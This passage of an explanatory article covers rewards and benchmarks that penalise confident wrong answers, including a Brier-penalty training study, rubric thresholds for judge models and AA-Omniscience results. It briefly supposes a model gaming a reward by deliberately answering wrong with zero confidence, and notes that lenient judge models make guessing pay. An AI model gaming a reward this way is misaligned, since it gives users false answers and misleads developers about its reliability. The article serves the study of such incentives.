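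The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability and lowers the reward otherwise. At $p = 0.6$, a model that says 60% gets an average reward of 0.36, and one that says 100% gets 0.20. When the stated confidence equals $p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also pick the answer that is most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right, and 60% stated confidence, would lose 0.24 points on average. Adding a point for a correct answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly under the Brier score, but not under the logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, whose penalties have no upper limit. Even with the added point, the same honest attempt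 would average about −0.07 under the logarithmic score, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on questions from HotpotQA that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. They compared their reward with ordinary right-or-wrong training, then tested both versions on six other sets of questions. The calibration error is in percentage points:

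| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The results on the other tests are better evidence about training incentives in general. On those tests, right-or-wrong training made the model's calibration worse than before training and barely improved its accuracy. In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Puri says that models trained this way become "more capable and more overconfident at the same time".

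The new reward also made the stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After right-or-wrong training, a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence. With the Brier penalty, the right answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the other tests. The changes to reward models that Leng and colleagues tried did not consistently improve this measure.

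Part of the gain came from having the model write out its doubts before stating a confidence, but most came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to write out its doubts lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points, whereas the newly trained model had an error of 9 points even when it skipped that step. Skipping it also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, which could matter to a company serving millions of users.

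An error of 21 points on unfamiliar tests is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. The experiments used one small model. The method also needs a stored answer for each training question, so somebody has to find the local-history page before a program can grade the confidence in "Edith Garner".

This reward also doesn't teach a model to abstain. A model that is 3% sure of a name earns slightly more on average by giving the name with 3% confidence than by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. The developer must still decide whether to show users such a guess, replace it with "I don't know" or add a hedge.

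### Scoring honesty on a five-point scale

When a program can't match a reply to a stored answer, a developer can have a judge model score it with a rubric. Suppose a rubric for AI feedback gives 5 points to a right answer, 3 to "I don't know" and 1 to a confident falsehood. Answering earns $5p + (1-p)$ on average, which is more than 3 only if $p$ is above 50%. For a rubric that gives $s_r$ points to a right answer, $s_a$ to abstaining and $s_w$ to a wrong answer, the threshold is

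$$t = \frac{s_a - s_w}{s_r - s_w}$$

Lowering the score for "I don't know" from 3 to 2 would halve the threshold to 25%.

The two remaining scores could go to hedged answers, with 4 for a right one and 2 for a wrong one. This matches the order in OpenAI's first Model Spec, but hedging is then never the single best choice. A plain answer earns the most on average above 50% confidence, "I don't know" earns the most below 50%, and all three earn 3 points at exactly 50%. Raising the score of a hedged right answer to 4.5 would make hedging the best choice between 40% and 67% confidence. A developer who wants useful hedges therefore has to choose the gaps between the scores as carefully as their order.

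All of this assumes that the judge model marks wrong answers as wrong. If it marked 40% of confident wrong answers as right, a confident wrong answer would earn 2.6 points on average instead of 1, and the threshold for answering would fall from 50% to 17%, even with the same rubric. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that judge models sometimes mark long wrong answers as right even in mathematics, where errors should be easier to catch.

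### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

The best-known current benchmark with such a penalty is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out those that are ambiguous or too easy. For one question, a model must give the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The models can't search, and they are told to answer only when confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

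A judge model then sorts the answers. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so guessing breaks even at 50% confidence. Partly right answers and abstentions count as zero. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that always abstained would have come fourth. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions.

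Scores have risen a lot since then. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 points. The table compares it with earlier models. The last two columns are derived from the published scores, and "misses" are all questions a model didn't get fully right.

| Model | Score | Right | Wrong | Share of misses answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
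| GPT-5 (2025) | −10 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 5 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The results for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 come from two snapshots of the older benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* and a later edition of the same page. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in its snapshot but ranked behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 33. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's result is more impressive than it looks in a direct comparison.

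The leading models have improved mostly by knowing more. When Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't give the right answer, it guessed wrong 49% of the time. Fable 5.2, the current leader, does so 57% of the time, but it misses far fewer questions, so users get many fewer false statements overall.

Other current models guess far less. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. Since its overall score is no higher than 64, it got at most about 66% of the questions right. A different penalty might produce a different winner. If each wrong answer lost three points, Fable 5.2 would score about 43, while a model with Gemini's 4% rate would score 44 with only half the questions right. Very small models can also have low rates, such as LFM3-1.7B's 8%, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

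Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking that combines nine evaluations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding wrong answers makes up 5%. Two other components, HLE-Diamond and a physics test, together make up another 20% and count only right answers.

The 5% component can penalize a model for replacing an abstention with a right answer, because it depends on the share of misses (wrong answers and abstentions) that are wrong answers. If Fable 5.2 switched from abstaining to answering correctly on 1% of all questions, it would have fewer misses but just as many wrong answers, so that share would rise from 57% to 60%. The loss on this component would slightly outweigh the gain in accuracy, lowering the model's index score by about 0.04 points. Using the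 benchmark's main score, right answers minus wrong ones, would avoid this.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, according to Kalai and colleagues. They add that companies often report only accuracy on SimpleQA, as Google did when it announced Gemini 3, against the intentions of the researchers who built the test. SimpleQA already sorts replies into right, wrong and not attempted, so a company that reports accuracy could publish the other two figures without running another test.
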